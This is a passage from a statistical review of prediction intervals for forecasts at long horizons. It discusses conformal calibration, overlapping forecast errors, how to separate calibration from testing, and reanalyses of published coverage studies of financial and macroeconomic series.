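| Random walk, forecast as an AR(1) | 78% | 78% | 67% | 71% |
| AR(1), every forecast one standard deviation too high | 59% | 78% | 69% | 74% |

Intervals built from past errors protect well against a wrong model, especially a biased one, but their coverage still falls when forecasting ten steps ahead. Overlap is probably only part of the reason, since the coverage of the formula's intervals also falls when the model is correct.

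### The rank rule of conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in a 2005 book, gives intervals of this kind a coverage guarantee in samples of any size. The guarantee holds for any shape of error distribution, but the past errors and the next one must be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent errors from a single distribution meet this condition.

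Given n past absolute errors, the next one is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. Ignoring ties, it is therefore no larger than the k-th smallest past error with probability k/(n + 1). For a coverage of p, the half-width is the k-th smallest past error, where k is (n + 1)p rounded up.

With nine errors and p = 0.9, the rank is 9, so the largest error becomes the half-width and coverage is exactly 90 percent. With eight errors, the rank is 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, rounded up to 9. There is no ninth error, so the interval is infinite. Wang and Hyndman get the same result by adding an infinite error to the past ones and taking an ordinary quantile. A finite 68 percent interval needs three errors. A 90 percent interval with a separate guarantee of 5 percent in each tail needs 19, because each limit then has its own rank.

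The running example has only eight separate errors, one too few for a 90 percent interval. This matters little, since the largest of the eight would still give 8/9, or 89 percent, coverage. A bigger problem is that the guaranteed coverage is an average over all the sets of errors that might have occurred. With nine independent errors, one set in ten gives an interval that will cover less than 77 percent of future outcomes.

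Using all 153 overlapping errors makes the interval finite, with the 139th smallest error as the half-width. But overlapping errors are not exchangeable, because neighbouring errors resemble each other and shuffling them would remove that pattern. The 14 errors larger than the half-width may all come from a single period of poor forecasts, so they provide much less information about the tail than 14 non-overlapping errors would.

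Choosing the width that would have covered 68 percent of past outcomes reverses the rolling test, which measures the coverage of a given width. The noise in empirical coverage therefore becomes noise in the interval's true coverage. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculations, the true coverage of a 68 percent interval has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and that of a 90 percent interval about 7.

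### When the quantiles come from two separate periods

The simulation by Chudý and colleagues, used earlier to illustrate long memory, also included an extreme case of overlap. They simulated 10,000 independent series of 260 daily observations with short memory and light tails. For each series, they centred a 90 percent interval on the series mean and set its limits from the quantiles of past moving averages, measured as deviations from that mean. They then checked whether the interval contained the average of the next h days.

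They also tried two adjustments: a bootstrap, which joins randomly chosen blocks of the data into many artificial series and computes averages from them, and a kernel estimator, which smooths the quantiles.

| Horizon (days) | Overlapping averages | Separate averages | Coverage of plain quantiles | Coverage with both adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 241 | 13 | 85% | 86% |
| 40 | 221 | 6 | 79% | 84% |
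| 60 | 201 | 4 | 73% | 82% |
| 90 | 171 | 2 | 62% | 80% |
| 130 | 131 | 2 | 48% | 78% |

At the longest horizon, only two of the 131 overlapping averages have no days in common, the one for days 1 to 130 and the one for days 131 to 260. Each of the others combines days from both halves. The quantiles of the 131 averages therefore describe how this one history moved between its two halves, and give little information about the range of possible 130-day averages.

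Part of the shortfall also arises because a past average shares its data with the series mean, and so lies closer to it than a future average does. With independent data, the difference from the mean has a variance of σ²/260 for a past average and σ²/130 + σ²/260, three times as much, for a future one. A normal interval based on the smaller variance would cover 66 percent of outcomes. The similarity of the overlapping averages accounts for most of the remaining drop to 48 percent. Rolling forecast errors avoid the problem of shared data, because each forecast uses only data from before its target, but they still overlap.

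The bootstrap alone raised coverage from 48 to 75 percent, and kernel smoothing alone raised it to 52 percent. With both, the median interval was 0.91 times as wide as the range of the middle 90 percent of outcomes. It should have been about 1.22 times as wide as that range, because the series mean is only an estimate. For a normal distribution, this shortfall in width implies 78 percent coverage, which matches the simulation.

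Under long memory, the same adjustments raised coverage only from 37 to 58 percent. Joining blocks at random removes the slow movements that connect distant parts of the series, and those movements account for much of the uncertainty about a long average.

### How many past errors to use

Old errors may come from a time when the series was easier or harder to forecast, while a few recent errors give noisy quantiles. Halkiewicz (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence*, derives a bound on the coverage error when the forecaster uses the m most recent errors from a series of length T. The part that depends on m is approximately

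Γ/√m + L m/T.

Γ grows with the dependence between errors, and L measures how fast their distribution changes. The sum is smallest at m = (ΓT/2L)^(2/3), so the best number of errors grows as T^(2/3) and the coverage error shrinks as T^(−1/3).

The result assumes that the distribution of the errors changes gradually, without sudden breaks, and that dependence between errors fades quickly. It also assumes that the density of the errors near the relevant quantile is neither zero nor infinite, and that the fitted forecasts are close to the ideal ones. If Γ equals 2L, the best m is T^(2/3), which is 42 in the running example. Those 42 errors contain only three separate targets, so there is little reason to rely on a rule derived for large samples here.

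Halkiewicz also argues that no procedure can achieve a smaller coverage error for all such series. This is false unless the procedure is restricted. The random intervals from the discussion of scoring, which are infinite with probability 90 percent and empty otherwise, have exactly 90 percent coverage for every series.

Halkiewicz compared using recent errors with using the full history of errors on six real series. With autoregressive forecasts, using recent errors lowered the average interval score by 14 percent at a horizon of one period, 13 percent at five and 15 percent at 22. The 90 percent intervals covered 89.3, 89.7 and 87.1 percent of outcomes at those horizons.

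The gains came mostly from financial returns. For US inflation and unemployment, the full history scored slightly better one period ahead. Halkiewicz recommends choosing m on held-out data, but the account of the experiments does not mention separate forecast origins for choosing m and for scoring it. If the same origins were used for both, some of the gain comes from the search over m.

Halkiewicz blames the low coverage at 22 periods on poorly specified models. Coverage was lowest for unemployment, at 81 percent. Overlap is another plausible cause, since unemployment is so persistent that its 22-month forecast errors share most of their shocks.

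The best m was also often far from T^(2/3). It was 17 for the S&P 500, which is 0.05 times T^(2/3), and 1,748 for European electricity demand, which is 4.6 times T^(2/3). Halkiewicz attributes the short windows for stock returns to strong dependence, but in the formula stronger dependence makes the best window longer. Rapid changes in volatility, which raise L, are a better explanation. The T^(2/3) rule may still describe how the window should grow with T. Across 93 series from the M4 forecasting competition, the estimated exponent was 0.61, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.81, after allowing for differences between yearly, quarterly and more frequent data.

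### Overlapping data behind each error

Each past error depends on its target and all the data in its estimation window. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (He and Yang, 2026) studies how this affects calibration, which here means estimating the error quantiles. The paper bounds the coverage error for a stationary series whose dependence fades quickly. With n errors, each depending on D + 1 consecutive observations, one term in the bound is proportional to √(D/n). A second term reflects how hard it is to learn how the errors vary with known conditions.

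In the running example, each error depends on 120 quarters, so D is 119. With n = 153, √(D/n) is 0.88. The bound multiplies this by an unknown constant, so it gives no useful guarantee in a sample of this size.

He and Yang prove that no calibration method can guarantee a better rate for every forecasting rule with the same D. They measure how often an outcome falls inside either the estimated interval or the ideal one but not both, so random intervals cannot score well. They also show that some rules with the same D are much easier to calibrate, because the difficulty also depends on how a rule uses its data. This fits the earlier finding that, in stable data, overlapping estimation windows reduced the effective number of trials only from 17 to 16.

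Intervals built from plain quantiles of past errors have the same width in calm and turbulent periods. One method addresses this by giving more weight to past errors from conditions similar to the present. It was tested in a simulation of one-step forecasts where the error variance depended on two known variables. A standard method that adjusts its intervals after each hit or miss covered 90 percent of outcomes overall, but only 71 percent when both variables were high. The weighted method covered 89 percent in those conditions. The simulation used 5,000 observations, and a shorter sample would give the weighted method fewer errors from similar conditions to use.

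### Modelling the correlation between errors

Wang and Hyndman use the correlation between multi-step errors to help set the interval. Their method, AcMCP, raises its estimate of the error quantile after a miss and lowers it after a hit, with a further correction if misses accumulate. It then adds a prediction of the next error from two models, a moving-average model of past h-step errors with h − 1 lags and a regression on the errors at shorter horizons.

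The coverage guarantee applies over a long run of forecasts and does not require a stationary series. But each outcome arrives h periods after its forecast, so the method corrects its errors slowly. The bound on the gap between empirical and nominal coverage includes h divided by the number of trials. With h = 20 and 153 trials, this term alone allows a gap of 13 percentage points.

Wang and Hyndman tested AcMCP on monthly spending in Australian restaurants and cafés, with 60 months of errors for calibration and 152 months for testing. Coverage of the nominal 90 percent intervals stayed between 86.5 and 91.6 percent at horizons from 1 to 12 months. The average interval was five times as wide at 12 months as at 1 month.

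The correlation model seems to contribute less than the feedback. A version without the correlation model had almost the same limits in a simulation and only slightly worse coverage in the spending data, although its intervals were wider in a test on electricity demand. The spending data contain only 12 separate 12-month periods, too few to measure small differences at that horizon.

### Many forecasts of the same few years

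Economic institutions often publish several forecasts of a given calendar year's growth. In *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, Krüger and Plett (2024) build intervals from the errors of such forecasts. Their German data contain 1,307 errors but only 32 target years, from 1991 to 2022. Few forecasts have exactly the same horizon, so Krüger and Plett model how the error distribution widens with the time left until the end of the target year.

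In a simulation with forecasts up to two years ahead, they compared adding errors from the same years with taking errors from more years. The table gives results for 80 percent intervals from their model with normal errors. The last column shows how far the interval score exceeded that of the true error distribution.

| Past errors | Target years | Coverage | Excess interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
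| 500 | 30 | 77.9% | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 78.1% | 0.12 |
| 500 | 60 | 78.6% | 0.07 |

Doubling the number of errors within the same 30 years hardly improved the intervals, while spreading 500 errors over 60 years nearly halved the excess score. Coverage was much better than in the 130-day simulation because there were at least 30 separate years instead of two periods, and the model has only a few parameters to estimate.

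To test the intervals for one year, Krüger and Plett fit the model on the errors from all the other years. This makes good use of a short sample, but the fit includes errors from later years, which a forecaster could not have known. Forecasts made more than a year ahead also have errors that overlap with those for neighbouring years. Leaving out the neighbouring years as well would remove this overlap.

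### Separating calibration from testing

A forecaster cannot test an interval on the same errors that set its width. If she sets the half-width to the 105th smallest of 153 absolute errors, 105 of the 153 past outcomes fall inside the interval, so empirical coverage is 68.6 percent however bad the forecasts are.

The calibration errors must therefore come from origins before the test origin. At test origin t, the latest usable error is from origin t − h, because that forecast's target ends at t. Wang and Hyndman use the same cut-off, as do He and Yang. Halkiewicz's printed algorithm is inconsistent because it computes errors only up to origin t − h but then selects them from t − 1 backwards. When h is above 1, this selection includes outcomes that have not happened yet.

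In the running example, suppose the forecaster calibrates on 42 errors. The first 42 come from origins 100 to 141. The target for the last one ends at quarter 161, so that quarter is the first possible test origin. If she also used the error from origin 160, its target would share 19 of its 20 quarters with the outcome she is trying to cover.

The calibration set moves forward with the test origin, and its last error always comes from a forecast made h quarters before that origin. Outcomes from early trials can enter later calibration sets and later estimation windows. With n consecutive calibration errors, the first test origin is R + h + n − 1, and the number of test trials is T − R − 2h − n + 2.

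| Calibration errors | Separate targets among them | First test origin | Test trials | Effective test trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 139 | 114 | 13 |
| 42 | 3 | 161 | 92 | 10 |
| 100 | 5 | 219 | 34 | 4 |

The effective numbers come from the earlier formula for intervals with a known centre and width. They are probably too high, because noise in the calibrated width affects many trials at once. No choice of n gives both a reliable width and an informative test.

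Choosing n or a forecasting model requires a third set of origins because of the search problem described earlier. The forecaster chooses using early trials, then measures coverage only on trials whose origins come after the last outcome from those trials.

After the test, the errors from its trials can help set the next interval. With n = 42, the interval issued at quarter 272 uses the errors from origins 211 to 252. If the forecaster uses all 153 errors instead, the width will be less noisy if the series is stable, but the test will have measured the coverage of a different method.

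## What long-horizon evaluations have found

Few studies have tested intervals at horizons that are long relative to the sample. Lunsford and West mention one by Granger and Jeon (2007), who forecast the level of GDP 10 and 15 years ahead and judged from graphs that actual GDP almost always fell inside the 90 percent intervals. Two larger studies also faced a shortage of separate trials. Chudý and colleagues avoid overlapping targets by using daily financial data, which provide a long enough sample, while Lunsford and West use annual economic data and accept the overlap.

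### The interval methods

The three simplest methods assume a model and a normal distribution. Lunsford and West (2024), in *Online-Only Appendix for An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, give the formulas for the average of the next h values. If the observations are independent, the interval has its centre at the window mean, and the error variance is the familiar σ²(1/h + 1/R). If the series is a random walk, the centre is the latest value and the variance is

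σ²(h + 1)(2h + 1)/(6h),

where σ² is now the variance of the change from one period to the next. This is close to hσ²/3 at long horizons. The first interval therefore narrows as the horizon grows, while the second widens.

The AR(1) lies between them because its forecast moves gradually from the latest value back to the mean. Estimates of α from short samples tend to be too low, so Lunsford and West correct them upwards. With 48 observations and an estimate of 0.90, the correction adds 0.08. If the corrected value reaches 1, they use the random walk instead.

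Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, use only the slow movements in the data. They multiply the observations in the window by a cosine wave and average the result, then repeat this for a small number q of waves. With eight waves and a window of 48 years, the waves have periods from 96 down to 12 years, so most business-cycle movements drop out. If the series has short memory, the mean square of the q averages, multiplied by R, estimates the long-run variance. The half-width is then

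t × √(1/h + 1/R) × the estimated long-run standard deviation,

where t comes from Student's distribution with q degrees of freedom.

For more persistent series, Müller and Watson use Bayesian weights to combine several models of long-run behaviour. The resulting intervals have the right coverage only on average over the models, so in a second version they widen the intervals until coverage is at least nominal for every degree of persistence considered. Both guarantees are large-sample results.

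Zhou, Xu and Wu (2010) proposed two simpler intervals around the window mean. One takes its limits from the quantiles of past averages, and the other multiplies a normal quantile by an estimated long-run standard deviation. Chudý and colleagues tested the first with the bootstrap and kernel adjustments described earlier, and the second with a t quantile in place of the normal one.

Another method tested was a bootstrap from Pascual, Romo and Ruiz. The forecaster fits an autoregressive model, draws from its residuals to simulate many future paths, averages each path over the horizon and takes percentiles of those averages.

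### Daily data with separate targets

Chudý and colleagues used S&P 500 returns from 1926 to 2014, the squares of those returns (a measure of volatility), and three-month US Treasury bill rates from 1954 to 2015. Each window covered 260 days, about a year of trading, and the horizons ranged from 20 to 130 days. Successive windows were spaced one horizon apart, so the windows overlapped but their targets did not.

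The table gives the coverage of 90 percent intervals. The figures in brackets are median interval widths at 130 days relative to the range of the middle 90 percent of outcomes.

| Method | Returns, 20 days | Returns, 130 days | Squared returns, 20 days | Squared returns, 130 days | Interest rate, 20 days | Interest rate, 130 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted quantiles | 89.9% | 81.6% (0.77) | 92.6% | 87.2% (0.31) | 89.3% | 75.9% (0.11) |
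| Long-run variance with t quantile | 87.7% | 78.2% (0.70) | 91.5% | 89.4% (0.37) | 92.3% | 81.9% (0.13) |
| Cosine averages, short memory | 86.1% | 84.9% (0.97) | 87.8% | 68.2% (0.13) | 64.4% | 25.0% (0.07) |
| Cosine averages, Bayesian | 88.0% | 93.3% (1.19) | 88.4% | 83.2% (0.24) | 90.3% | 72.4% (0.12) |
| Cosine averages, enlarged | 92.0% | 96.1% (1.43) | 89.5% | 86.0% (0.26) | 90.3% | 72.4% (0.12) |
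| Bootstrap, averaged forecasts | 82.5% | 62.6% (0.57) | 78.7% | 51.7% (0.10) | 42.5% | 45.7% (0.16) |

As explained earlier, small relative widths for a persistent series such as interest rates do not indicate great skill.

Chudý and colleagues report 178 trials for returns at 130 days, but with 23,535 observations, the count formula gives floor((23,535 − 260 − 130)/130) + 1 = 179. The reported percentages also fit 179 trials, since 146 hits out of 179 is 81.56 percent and no whole number of hits out of 178 gives that percentage. For interest rates, the formula gives 116 trials.

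If the trials are independent, coverage for returns at 130 days has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/179), or 2.2 percentage points. Coverage is 3.8 standard errors below 90 percent for the adjusted quantiles and 2.7 above it for the enlarged cosine intervals. Even if volatility clustering halved the effective number of trials, as in the earlier ARCH simulations, coverage for the adjusted quantiles would be 2.7 standard errors too low.

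The adjusted quantiles omit the 1/R term, which allows for error in the window mean. This omission can explain the whole shortfall. With normal, independent returns, it reduces coverage from 90 to 82 percent at this horizon, almost exactly the figure in the table. The same calculation gives 86 percent at 60 days and 84 percent at 90 days, somewhat below the measured coverages of 88.9 and 87.6 percent. Including the term would be an easy improvement.

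The enlarged cosine intervals, by contrast, are too wide. They allow for a persistence in the mean that stock returns hardly have, which makes them nearly twice as wide as the adjusted quantiles. At a nominal 67 percent, they covered 82 percent of outcomes, 4.3 standard errors too many, while the adjusted quantiles covered 61.5 percent, only 1.6 standard errors too few. The evidence that some intervals were too wide was therefore clearer at the 67 percent level than at the 90 percent level, which had revealed the intervals that were too narrow.

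No method produced reliable intervals for interest rates at the longest horizon. Coverage of the enlarged cosine intervals was more than six standard errors below target, even though they are designed to allow for persistence. One likely reason is that central banks often raise or cut rates in a series of steps, so the changes in the rate are themselves correlated. The short-memory version, which assumes that the rate will return to its average over the past year, covered only a quarter of outcomes.

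Chudý and colleagues favoured the bootstrap by reporting the better coverage from two volatility specifications, but its intervals still did badly. Its results are not fully comparable with the others because some trials seem to be missing. The percentages for squared returns at 130 days are possible with 60 or 120 trials but not with 179. For returns, the bootstrap worked better when they fitted the model to past averages instead of averaging its daily forecasts, with coverage of 73.7 percent against 62.6 percent at 130 days.

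### Can a year of daily data stand in for 65 years of quarterly data?

Chudý and colleagues chose a 260-day estimation window to imitate the 272 quarters of post-war economic data. Using daily data solves the problem of sample size, because a quarterly series would need 23,535 quarters, or nearly 5,900 years, to provide 179 separate trials. The post-war series is too short for even one trial, which requires 390 quarters (260 for the window and 130 for the forecast horizon).

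The daily test shows how a method performs with 260 observations and a horizon half as long as the window. Omitting the 1/R term, for example, would cause the same problem in quarterly data. But the test provides little evidence of how a method handles breaks, because 260 observations cover far less time in daily data. Breaks may be the main risk in a forecast for the next generation. Suppose average growth changes about once a decade. A daily window and its target together cover about a year and a half, so they usually fall within one regime. A quarterly window covers 65 years and contains six or seven regimes, and the next 32 years add about three more.

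Persistence also differs, and it strongly affects the interval's width. After the test, Chudý and colleagues used the adjusted quantiles to forecast average growth in US GDP per person. Their 67 percent interval is −0.88 to 4.65 percent for the next 10 years and −0.87 to 4.68 percent for the next 50, so averaging over five times as many years does not narrow it. If growth were independent across quarters, the 50-year interval would be about 55 percent as wide as the 10-year one.

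The reason is a setting called d, which measures how strong long memory is. It is 0 for short memory and 1 for a random walk, and negative values mean that high growth tends to precede low growth. Chudý and colleagues set d to 0.5 for GDP growth, the value they had used for squared daily stock returns. Success with those returns does not show that 0.5 suits GDP. Lunsford and West estimated d on windows of annual GDP growth in 17 countries and found a median of −0.2. These estimates come from short samples and are noisy, but they do not support 0.5.

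### Annual data with overlapping targets

Lunsford and West tested six models on 136 series, most of which run from the 1870s to 2020. The series cover ten variables, each for 7 to 18 countries. The first estimation window is 48 years long, the forecast origins are one year apart, and the intervals have a nominal coverage of 68 percent.

The series fall into two groups. The 92 plausibly stationary series are growth in GDP per person, productivity, money and population, along with inflation and stock returns. The 44 plausibly non-stationary series are short-term and long-term interest rates, real exchange rates, and the ratio of investment to GDP. Each series has one coverage figure under the rolling scheme and one under the recursive scheme, and the table shows the medians.

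| Model | Stationary, 10 years | Stationary, 25 years | Stationary, 50 years | Non-stationary, 10 years | Non-stationary, 25 years | Non-stationary, 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent observations | 50% | 42% | 27% | 13% | 9% | 4% |
| AR(1) | 70% | 66% | 54% | 55% | 40% | 31% |
| Random walk | 95% | 98% | 100% | 70% | 72% | 78% |
| Cosine averages, short memory | 64% | 58% | 49% | 35% | 22% | 12% |
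| Cosine averages, flexible memory | 73% | 67% | 58% | 56% | 39% | 33% |
| Cosine averages, unit root | 77% | 86% | 92% | 63% | 61% | 64% |

They conclude that the AR(1) and the flexible cosine model are reasonably well calibrated for stationary series at 10 and 25 years. For non-stationary series, they favour the random walk at the same horizons. At 50 years, they find no well-calibrated model for either type of series.

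Wrong assumptions about persistence clearly make interval forecasts worse. Random-walk intervals cover nearly every outcome of a stationary series because they are very wide. At a 50-year horizon, their median length is 24 times that of intervals that assume independent observations. This is close to the ratio of about 29 that the two variance formulas imply for a series of independent observations.

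The interval scores separate the poor models from the good ones but do not rank the good ones. For stationary series at 10 years, the random walk's median score is 3.15 times the independent model's, while the AR(1)'s is 0.99 times the independent model's. Despite their similar scores, the independent model covers only 50 percent of outcomes and the AR(1) covers 70 percent.

This happens because the score is flat near its minimum. The AR(1) intervals are typically 1.42 times as long. If their width is right and errors are normal, intervals shorter by that factor would cover 52 percent of outcomes and have an expected score only 5 percent higher. Lunsford and West reasonably prefer the AR(1), since it achieves much better coverage without a visibly worse score.

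For non-stationary series at 10 years, the AR(1) and the random walk have roughly half the independent model's score, with median ratios of 0.54 and 0.52. At 25 years, the median ratios are 0.79 and 0.83. The random walk has the lowest score of the six models in 48 percent of cases at 10 years but only 27 percent at 25.

### How much spread chance would produce

The coverage figures vary widely from country to country. Lunsford and West already reported considerable dispersion around medians near 68 percent in their five-variable 2021 version.

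The earlier formula for the effective number of trials shows how much coverage figures should vary by chance. The calculation below assumes that annual growth is independent from year to year with a known mean, and that the intervals have exactly 68 percent coverage. A beta distribution with the resulting mean and variance gives a rough range for the middle half of coverage figures. The last two columns show Lunsford and West's results for growth in GDP per person with the AR(1).

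| Horizon | Trials | Separate trials, at most | Effective trials | Standard error | Expected middle half | Actual middle half | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 93 | 10 | 20 | 0.10 | 61–76% | 61–80% | 70% |
| 25 years | 78 | 4 | 7 | 0.17 | 56–82% | 58–83% | 72% |
| 50 years | 53 | 2 | 3 | 0.27 | 48–92% | 33–76% | 58% |

At 10 and 25 years, chance alone can account for nearly all the variation in coverage between countries, so this variation doesn't show that the model suits the countries with coverage near 68 percent and fails in the others.

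At 50 years the spread is also about as wide as chance would make it, with 43 percentage points between the quartiles against an expected 44. Correct intervals would put only about a quarter of coverages between 58 and 81 percent. Lunsford and West find the same share for the flexible cosine model on stationary series, and cite it in support of their negative verdict. Allowing for an estimated mean in a rolling window raises the effective number of trials from three to about four, and the expected share to about a third. The wide spread is therefore very weak evidence of miscalibration.

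The low medians are better evidence. With so few effective trials, the distribution of coverage is skewed, and correct intervals would have median coverage of roughly 71 to 75 percent. The AR(1)'s median coverage is 58 percent for GDP growth and 54 percent for all stationary series.

### Shocks shared across countries

Wars, the post-war recovery and the inflation of the 1970s affected many countries at once, so the 92 stationary series are not independent. If they were, such a low median would be almost impossible under correct coverage. Lunsford and West also pool the series in each group and report where outcomes fell in the forecast distributions. For the AR(1) at 50 years, 43 percent of outcomes for the stationary series fell in the top fifth and only 10 percent in the bottom fifth, so the misses were mostly on the high side.

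The dates of the windows and targets may explain this. The first window for GDP growth covers 1871 to 1918, and the 50-year targets run from 1919–1968 to 1971–2020. Every target contains many post-war years, when growth and inflation were generally higher than in the early windows. This may be one large surprise that appears in dozens of series and most of their overlapping trials.

The same pooled figures give a rough test, since the middle three fifths of a correct forecast distribution should contain 60 percent of outcomes. The AR(1)'s middle three fifths contained 62 percent at 10 years, 57 percent at 25 and 46 percent at 50.

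The standard error depends on how many independent series the 92 are equivalent to. By the earlier calculation, 17 countries count as about five if their forecast errors have a correlation of 0.5. The variables are also related, since productivity drives GDP and money growth moves with inflation. If they form three independent groups, the 92 series count as about 15, which gives about 45 effective trials at three per series. The standard error is then 7 percentage points, and the shortfall is 1.9 standard errors. If the correlation between countries is 0.8, the 17 count as two and the shortfall is only 1.2 standard errors.

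These numbers are guesses, but plausible ones, and they leave the 50-year finding suggestive at best. The intervals performed badly over this one century, but that doesn't establish that the same models would usually fail at 50 years. The abstract of Lunsford and West's 2026 version in the *Journal of Econometrics* repeats the conclusions for 10 and 25 years but no longer includes the sentence about 50 years.

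The favourable results are uncertain too. For GDP growth at 25 years, seven effective trials in each of five effective countries give about 36 effective trials in total, and a standard error of 8 points. An observed coverage near 70 percent is then compatible with a true coverage anywhere from the mid-50s to the mid-80s. At 10 years the margin is about 9 points on each side, so that result is considerably more informative.

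### Good averages that hide poor intervals

The case for the random walk at 25 years is weaker than the pooled results suggest. Its median coverage for non-stationary series is 72 percent, and Lunsford and West note that coverage varies widely across individual series. They rely on the pooled forecast distributions, in which outcomes are spread fairly evenly, but their results for each variable show a different pattern.

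| Variable | Countries | Random walk, 10 years | Random walk, 25 years | Random walk, 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term interest rates | 9 | 66% | 48% | 62% |
| Long-term interest rates | 12 | 46% | 24% | 29% |
| Real exchange rates | 16 | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Investment relative to GDP | 7 | 74% | 83% | 55% |

At 25 years, the intervals are much too narrow for long-term interest rates and apparently too wide for real exchange rates, and these errors largely cancel when the results are pooled. A country's coverage at this horizon has a standard error of about 17 points, so the 24 percent coverage for interest rates is about 2.6 standard errors below the nominal 68 percent, even if the 12 countries are treated as a single observation. Volatility clustering would weaken that evidence somewhat, but the pooled figure still does not support using a 25-year random-walk interval for a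 bond yield.

The long calm before the First World War is a likely cause. Long-term rates moved little in the early windows, so the forecaster would have underestimated later changes. A recursive window keeps those calm years in every later estimate, and a 48-year rolling window drops them only gradually.

A similar difference between groups appears in *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026), which compares a neural network, a spline and BayesTFR, a Bayesian model. Averaged across populations, all three models' 80 and 95 percent intervals contained close to the stated share of outcomes. But for populations where fertility started between 1.5 and 2.1 children per woman, the coverage of BayesTFR's 80 percent intervals fell to about 63 percent in the last five years of the horizon. Its forecasts for this group were too high, and its intervals were narrower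 than the other two models' but scored worse. The group contains 140 combinations of population and forecast origin. If fertility fell in many of those populations at the same time, the 140 combinations amount to far fewer independent trials.

At shorter horizons, *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* tested 68 percent intervals for US output growth, inflation, the federal funds rate and credit spreads. At horizons of one year or more, the intervals for output growth and inflation contained more than 68 percent of outcomes, while coverage for the funds rate and credit spreads was closer to 68 percent. Results on Christoffersen's tests were worse at eight quarters, where the intervals for output growth and interest rates rarely passed for both coverage and independence. Overlapping forecast periods can make even correct intervals fail the independence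 test, so the coverage figures are easier to interpret than the test results.
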